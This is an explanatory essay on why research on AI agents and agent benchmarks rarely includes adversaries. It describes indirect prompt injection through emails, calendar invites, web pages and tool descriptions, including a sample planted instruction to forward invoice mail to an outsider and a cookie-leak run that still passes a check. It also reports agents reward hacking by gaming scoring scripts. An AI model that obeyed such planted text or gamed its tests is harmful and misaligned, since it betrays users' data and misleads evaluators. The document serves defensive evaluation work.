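# Why research on the capabilities of AI agents tends to leave out adversaries

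## What does it mean to leave adversaries out of agent research?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more strictly, as a system that takes in its surroundings, keeps track of what has happened over several turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes something outside itself. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent under either definition. Someone who fools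 an agent may cause the loss of money or files, rather than just a bad answer.

Researchers use capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how good agents are. OSWorld has 369 tasks on a simulated desktop computer, and WebArena has 812 on simulated websites. In a typical run, the researchers put the machine into a known starting state and give the agent an instruction. The agent looks at the screen, clicks or types, and looks again, until it signals that it has finished or reaches a step limit. A program then checks whether the machine ended in the state the task required, and the average over all tasks is the headline score. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classes both benchmarks as clean environments, meaning their designers built no disturbances into them.

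An adversary is a person or system that chooses its actions to make the agent, or the measurement of it, fail. Research leaves adversaries out when nobody takes that role in the experiment and the authors do not discuss who might take it in real use.

### One errand and the strangers in it

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Dana's email about the budget review and book an hour with her next week. The agent starts with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, both of which the user has good reason to trust.

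The agent then searches the inbox, where it reads text from strangers, because anyone who knows the address can send an email. Attackers already exploit this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes messages, analysed by the security company Barracuda, that contained an ordinary lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the AI assistant that summarises the inbox. The senders hid the instructions with tricks such as invisible styling and zero-width characters, so the person looking at the email sees nothing odd. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

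Dana's email links to a page with the agenda, and the agent opens it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two smaller sources, and confirmed about 15,300 instructions aimed at AI systems on some 11,700 pages. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser never displays. Not all of this is crime, since some site owners want flattering treatment in AI answers and others want to keep automated readers away from their content.

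Next the agent reads the calendar to find a free hour, and the title and description of an event come from whoever sent the invitation. Zorz (2026), in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, reported that email security firms were warning of a sharp rise in attacks by calendar invite. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, had earlier tested the effect of planted text on Google's Gemini assistants. They sent emails, invitations and shared documents containing such text to their own accounts, then asked the assistants everyday questions, such as what meetings were coming up. The text took effect in 14 attack scenarios, with results ranging from deleted appointments to opened windows in a connected home. Google deployed several defences after the researchers reported the problem, and the researchers judged that such measures could greatly reduce the risk.

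To make the booking, the agent calls a calendar tool and perhaps a room-reservation service. The service's operator writes both the text the service returns and the tool's description, which the agent reads before it calls anything. Chu points to malicious tool providers who hide instructions in these descriptions. Dana's reply to the invitation brings in more outside text. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, a sentence that entered this week can reappear in an unrelated job next month.

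### How planted text becomes an instruction

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads while doing its task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave an early description of it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They wrote that people had previously assumed attackers type prompts directly into the language model, and argued that applications built on such models blur the line between data and instructions.

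A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, Dana's email and the calendar entries as one long text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces agent hijacking to this mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted data, an old problem in computer security. Suppose a stranger's email contains a line telling the assistant to forward every message with the word "invoice" to an outside address before it books anything. If the model treats that line as part of the job, the agent forwards the mail using permissions the user gave it, so the attacker needs no password. The meeting may well appear in the calendar as requested, and the user may notice nothing.

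### Who the adversary can be

The stranger with the email is a third party who plants content, and the user is the victim. *SoK* (2026), an overview of ways to attack agents, calls this third party the "malicious content provider" and adds that they may never have used the agent.

A user can also be the adversary, by asking for harm. For example, a user might tell the agent to search a shared mailbox for a colleague's medical details and draft a blackmail note, which the agent should refuse to do. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), on coding agents that control robots, separates its test cases by where the harmful intent comes from. With a malicious user, the request is the problem, whereas under indirect injection both the user and the request are innocent. Good results on one kind of case are little evidence of good results on the other. An agent that refuses every blackmail request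 may still forward mail on a stranger's instructions, since forwarding mail is an ordinary task.

The last possible adversary is the agent being tested. Suppose the scoring program for the errand only checks that a file lists a meeting with Dana, and the agent edits the file instead of arranging the meeting. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, defines as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended work. "Adversary" is a slightly strained word for such an agent, because it need not be malicious. But the test's designer, like any defender, faces something that searches for gaps, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) presents reward hacking as a threat to guard against in the scoring system.

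Reward hacking is not rare when agents have the opportunity. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted optional shortcuts in synthetic machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid work lowered the figure by only 6.2 percentage points. Because the shortcuts were planted, this result doesn't show how many ordinary benchmarks have them. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an automated auditor examined ten popular agent benchmarks and produced exploits that earned near-perfect scores on most of them without solving any tasks.

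### Accidents are different

Agents can face problems that no adversary caused, such as pages that fail to load, pop-ups that cover buttons and calendar tools that time out. In their benchmark AgentHijack, Sun and colleagues added nine such problems to the OSWorld tasks, including lost network connections, changed screen resolution and stray clicks. They found that even minor ones could substantially reduce agents' success. The benchmark's name is confusing, because CAISI uses "agent hijacking" for deliberate attacks and AgentHijack contains none.

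An accident can do as much damage as an attack, but an adversary deliberately looks for an input that makes the system fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure and will probably report that the system is flawless. An adversary who can work out which input fails can cause the failure deliberately. An agent's good record against pop-ups and slow tools is therefore weak evidence that it can resist attack.

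Some cases look like attacks but are not, because nobody chose the input to make the agent fail. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes unintentional prompt injection, where a badly worded request happens to override the system's instructions. A user may also pursue a legitimate goal without realising that it will cause damage in the current circumstances.

### Threat models

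A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. One sentence would be enough for the errand: an outsider wants copies of the user's private mail, knows the user's address and which assistant the user has, and can send emails and invitations but cannot alter the developer's instructions.

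A reader can check whether the experiment matches that sentence. Without it, Carlini and colleagues argue, the claim that a defence works is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model. Figures from different studies also can't be compared without it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, states that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model.

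A threat model does not have to address every threat. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body W3C, asks developers to list known threats even when dealing with them is out of scope. An author who writes "we assume that all emails in the test are trustworthy" has therefore done part of the work of threat modeling, and has told the reader that the results depend on that assumption.

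### Three measures from ten tasks

A benchmark might have ten errands like the one above. The agent first does them with nobody interfering and completes eight. Its benign utility, the share of tasks it completes without an attack, is 80%.

The researchers then plant one hidden instruction in the material for each errand and run all ten again.

| Outcome of the attacked run | Runs |
|---|---|
| User's task done, planted instruction ignored | 5 |
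| User's task done, planted instruction also followed | 2 |
| Only the planted instruction followed | 1 |
| Neither | 2 |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, which is 30% here. Utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes correctly while an attack is present, but papers differ on whether to count the runs in the second row. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used security benchmark, counts a run only if it has no adversarial side effects, which gives 50%. *Kairos* (2026), on a system that polices agents' actions, defines the measure as the percentage of user tasks completed in the injection cases, which would appear to give 70%. Since the same ten runs can produce either figure, it is worth checking which definition a paper uses.

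None of these numbers is enough by itself, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. *CT0* (2026), on a language model for cybersecurity, reports a less extreme case in which one guard program cut successful attacks from 16 in 64 to 4 in 64, but the agent completed 13 of 32 benign tasks with the guard and 23 without it. Another guard did better on both measures, with 2 successful attacks in 64 and 22 of 32 benign tasks completed. *Kairos* multiplies benign utility by one minus the attack success rate to get a combined score (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the ten errands), but this score doesn't show how much of the loss came from failed tasks and how much from successful attacks.

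The success rate also depends on the number of tries. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can send more than one email.

### A scale for reading agent papers

A reader who picks up a paper on agents can place it on one of four steps:

1. The authors write nothing about adversaries.
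2. They mention adversaries as a limitation, typically in a sentence near the end.
3. They state a threat model.
4. They test the agent under attack and report what happened.

This is only a reading aid. It does not grade quality, and a good paper on planning may sit on the first step. A paper can also sit on different steps for different adversaries. A team that audits every run for reward hacking has tested one kind of adversary but learned nothing about planted emails. An attack without a threat model does not really reach the fourth step, because readers can't tell what the resulting rate measures. Results on that step also depend heavily on whether the attack was adaptive, meaning designed or revised in response to the system it targets.

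Even authors who write about controlling agents do not always reach the third step. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 systems for managing what agents may do on a user's behalf and finds no threat model for six of them.

### Why silence assumes benign inputs

A benign input is a text, file, web page or tool result that nobody has written to mislead the agent. Authors on the first step never claim that their inputs are benign, so it may seem unfair to say that they assume it. The assumption is in the arithmetic. Write R for the result of a run, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and E for the environment that the benchmark's designers built. An ordinary capability score is

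average over tasks of R(task, E).

Now let an adversary add some text δ to the environment, chosen from a set A of additions that the threat model allows. Carlini and colleagues define robustness for image classifiers by the worst loss an adversary can cause within such limits, and the counterpart for agents is

average over tasks of the lowest R(task, E + δ) for any δ in A.

If A contains only the empty addition, the second formula reduces to the first. So anyone who offers the ordinary score as a measure of how well an agent will do in use is assuming this about A, knowingly or not.

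The authors can correctly reply that they described a test and did not promise the same result in anyone's inbox. For many scientific questions, the test is what matters. But it is a mistake to treat the 80% as a forecast, as the authors might in their own abstract or a company might when choosing a product.

A more interesting reply is that benign inputs are the normal case. Khodayari and colleagues found a confirmed instruction on about eight pages in a million in a web crawl, and when they tried such instructions on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. They searched for known phrasings, so the true prevalence is probably higher, but the benign assumption would still be close to accurate for an agent that read pages at random. In the errand with Dana, by contrast, the sender of a malicious invite picks the victim, words the text to suit the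 assistant and can try again. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and that each model fell to at least one attack, though not necessarily the same one.

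## How often do agent papers and products leave adversaries out?

The most direct measure would be the share of agent papers at the main machine-learning and language conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL) that state a threat model, but nobody appears to have published it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), a review of attacks and defences, scanned those four conferences and several others by hand. But it kept only papers with a substantial focus on security, so its list can't show how many other agent papers there were.

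The closest thing to a count is the small review of 21 permission systems from the previous section, which found no stated threat model for six of them. People who design permission systems have more reason than most to think about attackers, so ordinary agent papers probably leave out threat models more often.

The remaining evidence comes from reviews that researchers did for other reasons but that include a column for safety, robustness or attacks. None of these columns matches the question exactly.

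### Papers on evaluating agents

The broadest sample comes from Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*. They searched arXiv and Google Scholar for work on agents and evaluation published between January 2023 and April 2025, screened 138 papers and kept 84. They then recorded which of four kinds of measure each paper contained. Technical measures, such as task success or speed, appeared in 83% of the papers, and safety and governance measures appeared in 53%. Human-centred measures, such as user trust, appeared in 30%, as did economic measures.

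The 53% counts every paper that reported at least one safety measure. The safety category includes adversarial robustness, but also regulatory compliance, explainability, value alignment, fairness audits and the analysis of failure rates. A paper that reported only how often its agent crashed would be counted, so the 53% is not the share of papers that tested an adversary.

A paper that measures "robustness" may not include an adversary. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the word to mean stable output when inputs vary or the environment changes. Its examples include typos, paraphrased instructions, irrelevant or misleading context, and tools that return errors. Most of these are accidents in the sense used in the previous section.

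The share of papers that tested an adversary is therefore probably 53% or lower. It could be slightly higher because the codebook Jafari Meimandi and colleagues used lists robustness to "adversarial examples in narrow performance settings" under technical measures, so a paper with only that kind of test might not be counted in the safety category. There are probably few such papers.

It is still likely that most of the 84 papers tested no adversary. About 45 had a safety measure of some kind, which leaves about 39 with none. If just four of the 45 measured only something like compliance or fairness, the number without an adversary rises to 43, which is more than half. The safety category is so broad that it seems likely at least four did. Slightly more than four would be needed if a few of the other 39 papers had adversarial tests listed under the technical heading.

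The paper's percentages also contain an error. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, but in only 83% of the whole sample. If the two groups make up the sample, the overall figure has to lie between 87% and 96%. The overall figure for human-centred measures, 30%, is also lower than the figures for academic papers (34%) and industry papers (57%). The paper may have mixed denominators, since an appendix gives percentages both of all the papers examined and of those that qualified. The mistake may not affect the safety figure of 53%, but that figure is best treated as approximate until someone recounts it from the coded records.

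*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) gives a rough idea of how attention to adversaries has changed. It sorted some 260 papers on validating agents, found in a search that ended in March 2026, by their main topic. Agent behaviour was the largest category. When adversarial security was separated from ordinary functional safety, it was the main topic of only two papers from before 2025. Among papers from 2025 onwards, adversarial security was no longer the smallest category. This fits the account by Chhabra and colleagues, who write that the first agent benchmarks measured competence under controlled conditions and that evaluation moved towards safety and control as agents came closer to real use.

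Counting papers by main topic misses those that run an attack as a side experiment, which is where one would expect to find adversaries in capability research. But the shift suggests that current practice may be better than it appears in samples ending in early 2025, such as the 84 papers.

### Medical agents

In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) reviewed 49 papers on medical agents from October 2023 to June 2025. They selected these from 137 articles after searching five sources, including PubMed and arXiv. For each paper, they marked 29 features as fully, partly or not implemented, including "Safety Guardrails & Adversarial Robustness".

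| Feature | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and adversarial robustness | 3 | 14 | 32 |
| Benchmarking and simulation | 39 | 9 | 1 |

Both rows describe the same 49 papers, so sampling differences can't explain the contrast. Most of these teams tested their agents on a substantial benchmark or in a realistic simulation, but in most of the papers the reviewers found no effort to address attacks.

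The full label required several layers of safeguards, automated detectors, adversarial evaluation and a quick way to fix problems. An isolated filter, or occasional human review without systematic testing, was enough for the partial label. By these definitions, the share of papers with systematic attack tests is much closer to 3 in 49 (6%) than to 17 in 49 (35%).

However, the labels measure defences, so they have no obvious place for a team that attacks its own undefended agent and reports that the agent fails, even though this is the kind of test most agent researchers leave out. The feature also covers agents that somebody steers off course by accident, so a filter for dosing errors might get a partial label even if its designers had no adversary in mind. Vatsal and colleagues describe their labels as decision aids rather than hard thresholds.

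The sample excludes papers whose only contribution was a dataset, so it is a poor guide to medical benchmarks. It also includes agents that search for drug candidates or predict the results of clinical trials, and it is harder to see who would plant an instruction for them than for an agent that talks to patients.

### Agents that do security work

Even security researchers often leave adversaries out when they evaluate agents. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026. The agents in these papers do tasks such as looking for software vulnerabilities, probing networks, analysing malware and sorting security alerts. Six of the papers measured robustness to prompt injection and ten measured an attack success rate, while 32 measured cost or token use.

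The two lists overlap and together contain 11 different papers. One more paper measured how well a network-defence system held up against poisoned data, so 12 papers measured an attack on an AI system or a defence against such an attack.

Most of the 12 are about attacks on AI. Nie and colleagues meant to exclude work that mainly studies the security of agents themselves, but their category for attacks on models and tests of robustness contains ten papers, including AgentDojo. That category includes five of the six papers on prompt-injection robustness and nine of the ten papers with an attack success rate.

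Of the 90 papers outside the category, only three are among the 12. These are a paper on a phishing detector, the study with poisoned data, and a conceptual study on training cyber-defence agents. So among papers where the agent is a tool for security work and attacks on AI are not the topic, about 3% measure what happens when someone attacks the agent.

This is odd because these agents routinely handle hostile material. An agent that analyses malware reads code that a criminal wrote, and an agent that investigates intrusions reads logs that the intruder may have influenced. But the experiments rarely include an adversary who knows that a language model will read the material and writes something to influence it. Nie and colleagues describe an exception, a vulnerability scanner that its designers tested against misleading code comments and manipulated package metadata.

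The review is a better guide to security research than to agent research in general. Its 100 papers come from 73 venues, and only eight are from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR combined. Nie and colleagues excluded work that exists only as a preprint. They also recorded only what a paper explicitly describes, so they could have missed an attack test that a paper barely mentions. They found five papers that measured whether agents stay within their authorised scope, which bears on the agent itself as a possible adversary, but four of those five are already among the 12.

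### Surveys of deep research agents

When papers leave adversaries out, the surveys that summarise them can do the same. Deep research agents search the web over many rounds and write a long report with citations, so they constantly read pages written by strangers. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which surveys security research up to September 2026, cites five earlier surveys of search and deep research agents. It says these surveys systematically review how such systems work, how developers optimise them and how researchers evaluate them, but that "they focus only on capability". It adds that GAIA, BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench, three tests of research ability, include no adversary.

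This judgement comes from authors who were arguing that their own survey was needed, and they did not classify a sample of capability papers to support it. Anyone can check it by reading the five surveys. If it is right, a newcomer who learns the field from those surveys will read a lot about improving agents but very little about who might mislead them.

Security researchers leave things out too. Of the 34 security studies that Luo and colleagues coded, none ran an end-to-end poisoning test on a commercial product, and none considered an attacker who controls part of the supply chain, such as a search service or a tool server. The sample can't show how common threat models are in agent research as a whole, because it included only studies with an explicit threat model or security goal.

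### What developers disclose about their products

The best evidence about products is what companies choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. Each had to be publicly available, usable for general tasks and able to do most of a task independently. It also needed either substantial public interest or a large or prominent developer. The list has 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. Annotators filled in 45 fields per agent from public documents, and at least one other annotator reviewed each entry.

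| What the developer has made public | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |

Of the 30 agents, 25 have no published internal safety results, and the annotators found no capability benchmarks for 21. Staufer and colleagues emphasise the gap between capability and safety reporting. That gap is real, but with 9 agents reporting capability benchmarks and 5 reporting safety results, it is smaller than the research papers would suggest. Much of the missing reporting on adversaries is part of a more general lack of reporting on how well these products work.

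Information was missing from 66% of the safety fields for business platforms, compared with 44% for chat applications. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with information in all eight fields.

A published safety result may not involve an attack on the agent. The leading AI companies' safety documents cover catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse, but few of the evaluations test the whole agent rather than just the model inside it. Quite possibly, fewer than five products have published results on, for example, instructions hidden in web pages.

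A developer can document a defence without documenting a test of it. Perplexity has published research on reducing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation for Comet, its browser agent. Security researchers found several prompt-injection vulnerabilities in Comet during 2025.

### Why silence does not prove that nobody tested

Some of the 25 developers may have attacked their own agents and kept the results private, perhaps because publishing them would help attackers or worry customers. HubSpot, which makes one of the business platforms, had an outside firm do penetration testing but published neither the method nor the results. Outside researchers are presumably also attacking many of the 18 products with a bug bounty or reporting channel, and their findings may never become public.

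The index's method can't distinguish a developer with unpublished attack results from one with no results if neither replied to the annotators. The annotators wrote "None found" when they found no public information and kept "None" for confirmed absence. They did not test the agents themselves. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 provided substantive comments.

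Missing disclosure still matters because customers and researchers can't use results they can't see. But some developers may have run the tests without publishing the results, so the number who skipped the tests remains unknown.

The earlier edition of the index, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems available at the end of 2024. It found public internal safety evaluations for 5 of them and external ones for 6. The share with internal evaluations rose from 7% (5 of 67) to 17% (5 of 30) in the later 2025 edition, but the change in which systems were listed could explain the whole increase. The 2025 edition used different criteria and concentrated on fewer, more prominent products, whereas 18 of the 67 earlier systems were academic projects.

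The 2025 figures are also almost a year old, so they don't include agents released since then or anything developers disclosed about the older agents during 2026.

### What range the evidence supports

The paper counts give rough lower and upper figures for the share of papers that tested an adversary. The strict column below includes only clear cases, and the generous column also includes doubtful ones.

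| Sample | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| 84 papers on evaluating agents, to April 2025 | not known | about 53% |
| 49 papers on medical agents, to June 2025 | 6% | 35% |
| 100 papers on agents for security work, to March 2026 | 3% (of the 90 not about attacks on AI) | 12% (of all 100) |

On these figures, between about half and 97% of agent papers leave adversaries out of their experiments. The range combines results from three different kinds of paper, so it isn't a confidence interval. The lower end is hard to believe, because it would be right only if nearly every safety measure in the broad sample was an attack test. The upper end comes from one specialised field. It is safe to say that most agent papers leave adversaries out. Nearly all papers whose main subject is capability may do so, but nobody has shown this for a general sample, and a precise figure such as 90% would be a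 guess.

The range applies only to the last step of the four-step scale, where authors test under attack. The reviews did not record how many authors mention adversaries as a limitation or state a threat model without testing it, so there is no sound estimate for those steps.

### A census that would narrow it

Getting a better answer would take a fairly modest project. It could cover every main-conference paper from one year of NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL that runs an experiment with an agent, under a definition fixed in advance. Researchers could count these papers in the published proceedings to get the denominator that is currently missing.

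A random sample would be enough. To estimate a share p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, the number of papers needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

For a margin of error of five percentage points, this gives a sample of about 140 papers if the true share is 10%, and about 385 if it is 50%. A sample of 400 would be enough in either case. Estimating the share separately for each conference, with the same precision, could take nearly 400 papers from each.

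For every paper, the coders would record:

- which of the four steps it reaches, separately for outsiders who plant content, malicious users and the agent itself;
- whether the agent reads anything that an outsider could have written;
- whether any attack was static or adaptive;
- whether the authors present their results as evidence about real use;
- whether security is the paper's main subject.

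The item about outside material is probably the most useful. The absence of planted emails is unsurprising for an agent that proves theorems in a sealed environment, but worth questioning for one that shops on the open web. A single percentage for both kinds of agent would obscure how often adversaries are left out for the second kind. Security papers also need to be counted separately, because otherwise a rise in papers about attacks would look like a change in how capability researchers work.

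The coders would have to read the papers, appendices included, and copy out the passage that justifies each decision. A keyword search could help find passages but could not classify them. As the evaluation reviews show, "robustness" often refers to typos and broken tools, and some authors use "adversarial" for a debate between agents on the same side.

Two people should code each paper independently, and simple agreement between them would be a misleading check. Suppose that 10% of papers test an adversary, and that two careless coders each tick 10% of the boxes at random. They will agree on 82% of the papers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

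κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The careless pair would score about 0. A pair that agreed on 95% of the papers, with the same chance agreement, would score 0.72.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) is a good model for publishing the results. It scans 55 papers and records, among other things, which measures of agreement between raters they report. It provides the codes for every paper with a reason for each, and pins the exact version read with an identifier and a checksum. It also includes an audit file that lets others check one of the codes mechanically against the full text. With records like these, a critic who thinks a paper did state a threat model can point to the row and correct it.

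Products would need a separate survey, because private tests don't appear in public documents. The simplest version would ask each developer whether it has tested the complete agent under attack, and allow the answers "yes, published", "yes, unpublished" and "no". Companies that don't reply should be counted separately, not as "no". Few companies commented on the AI Agent Index, so promising to publish only the totals might get more replies.

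The paper census is feasible. If two coders each code all 400 papers at twenty minutes a paper, the coding will take about 270 hours, or roughly seven weeks of full-time work for one person. Picking out the agent papers and settling disagreements will take additional time.

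## How does benchmark design leave the adversary out?

Most researchers who test an agent use a benchmark that someone else built. If its designers included no adversary, later papers that report a score on it have none either, and often the researchers made no decision about security. The design choices that matter most are where the text that the agent reads comes from and what counts as success.

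### Whose text the agent reads

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned real issues from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into 2,294 programming tasks. For each task, a model reads an issue (typically a bug report or feature request) and the project's code, then writes a patch. The patch succeeds if it applies cleanly and passes all the task's tests.

Strangers wrote the issues, just as strangers write the emails in the errand with Dana, but the selection of tasks makes it very unlikely that any of them were hostile. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. An issue therefore reached the benchmark only after a project had accepted a fix. Nearly nine in ten of the issues also date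 from before 2023, when few people had any reason to write instructions for a coding agent. By contrast, an agent working on a live project may read an issue minutes after someone posts it, before any maintainer has seen it.

The paper's sections on limitations, ethics and societal impact do not mention an attacker. The societal impact section does raise AI safety, but the concern is code agents that misinterpret what people want.

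For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working replicas of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and filled them with data sampled from real sites. The replicas run on the researchers' own machines, and a script resets them to a fixed starting state. Zhou and colleagues avoided live websites because changing content and tests meant to block bots would make comparisons between agents unfair. One example task is to delete the reviews of "the scammer Yoke", but Yoke is a fixed piece of data, and nobody plays a scammer who responds to the agent. The main text does not discuss attacks on the agent.

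*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) controls most of what the agent sees, although some of its browser tasks use live websites. The researchers took task ideas from their own experience and from forums and tutorials. Nine of them then prepared each task's starting state, including its files and open windows, and wrote a script to check the result. Everything runs in a virtual machine, which protects the researchers' real computers from lasting damage if the agent makes a mistake but does not test how the agent would handle a hostile file.

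Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions with set answers, many of which require browsing live web pages. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses GAIA to study how much results vary between runs, partly because its agents retrieve live web results. Anyone with a website could in principle write something that a GAIA agent reads, but the test includes no planted content and scores only the answer. *AIOS* (2024) notes that GAIA deliberately leaves out actions such as uploading files and posting comments, which limits the harm an agent could do if a page misled it. Mialon and colleagues use "robustness" to mean doing as well as an average person on such questions, rather than resisting an adversary.

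The remaining established benchmark, tau-bench, has agents deal with the customers of an airline and a shop. A language model plays each customer, following instructions that the designers wrote. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined how tau-bench grades the agents. A program compares the company's database with the expected final state, or looks for required text in the agent's reply. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. A customer who makes such a request is fairly close to an adversary, but the designers fixed the customer's instructions in advance, and nobody revises them to find a request that the agent would grant.

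Some newer benchmarks take into account that the agent might cheat. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) presents AGENT4SCI, which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results. Each task starts from a human-verified reproduction of the published work, and the agent has no access to the held-out test data. A separate agent computes the score, and an auditing agent inspects every run for signs of gaming. OWE-Bench (2026) also discusses reward hacking, though two benchmarks can't establish a trend.

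| Benchmark | Who wrote what the agent reads | What counts as success | Step on the four-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | GitHub users, in issues that led to accepted fixes, and the projects' programmers | The patch applies and all tests pass | 1 |
| WebArena | Users of real sites, in data copied to fixed replicas | The answer matches, or the site shows the required result | 1 |
| OSWorld | Mostly the benchmark's authors, plus some live websites | A script finds the required final state | 1–3 |
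| GAIA | The question writers and anyone with a public web page | The answer matches the set answer | 1–3 |
| tau-bench | A language model that plays the customer on the designers' instructions, and the designers themselves | The database or the reply matches what the designers expect | 1–3 |
| AGENT4SCI | Researchers, in published code that a person has verified | A better score on held-out data, with an audit for gaming | 4 for the agent itself |

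The entry "1–3" means the test contains no attack, which rules out step 4. A sentence about attackers in the paper could move the benchmark from step 1 to step 2, but would not change what the score measures.

Text from outsiders is common in these benchmarks, but their designs lack an outsider who knows that an agent will read the text and words it accordingly.

### An average and a worst case

A capability score is an average over a fixed set of tasks:

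capability score = (1/N) × Σ R(tᵢ, Eᵢ)

N is the number of tasks, tᵢ is the i-th task, Eᵢ is its environment and Σ means the sum over all N tasks. As before, R is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Security concerns the worst that an attacker can bring about:

worst-case harm = (1/N) × Σ max H(tᵢ, Eᵢ + δ), with the maximum taken over every δ in A

Again, δ is the attacker's addition to the environment and A is the set of additions the threat model allows. H is 1 if the attacker gets what they want and 0 if not. The "max" means the attacker uses whichever addition works best on each task. H replaces R because an agent can complete the user's task and still carry out the attacker's.

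Suppose testers write three versions of a planted instruction for each of ten errands. The agent follows exactly one version on six of the errands and none on the other four. It has followed 6 of 30 planted instructions, so the average attack success rate is 20%. But an attacker who finds the right version for each errand succeeds on 6 of 10, or 60%. The worst case could be even higher, because a real attacker can write a fourth version.

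Adding tasks to a benchmark improves the estimate of an agent's average performance but barely improves the estimate of its worst case. If an agent's true success rate is 80%, the standard error of its score is about 4 percentage points with 100 tasks and 2 points with 400. These figures assume that future tasks will resemble the sampled ones, but an attacker looks for inputs that don't.

Agents also behave differently from run to run, so R and H can change even when nothing in the environment does. One of the main complaints in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026), a short article on testing agents that do security work, is that researchers typically report one run or a mean. The article recommends repeating runs and reporting the worst result, the variance and the frequency of security-critical failures. Even a low frequency matters. If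 an agent leaks a password on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of getting it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Good practice in benchmark design makes it harder to include an attacker who adapts. Zhu and colleagues recommend that designers freeze the environment when they release a benchmark and avoid websites that keep changing. Among OSWorld's Chrome tasks, for example, website changes had broken 13 of 46, which lowered one leading agent's measured success by 28 percentage points. A frozen environment can include a static attack, but an adaptive attack has to change with the agent under test. Two agents then no longer face the same test, which makes a comparison between them harder to interpret.

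### How an agent can leak a password and still pass

One of OSWorld's checks tests whether the browser's Amazon cookies are gone. Cookies are small pieces of data that can keep a user logged in. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent send these cookies to an outsider before deleting them as the user asked. The check would still record a success, because the cookies are gone from the browser.

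The script examines only part of the machine's state at the end of a run. Two runs that leave that part the same get the same score, whatever else happened in them. In this task, the script examines the browser's list of cookies, which contains none from Amazon after either the honest run or the run with the leak.

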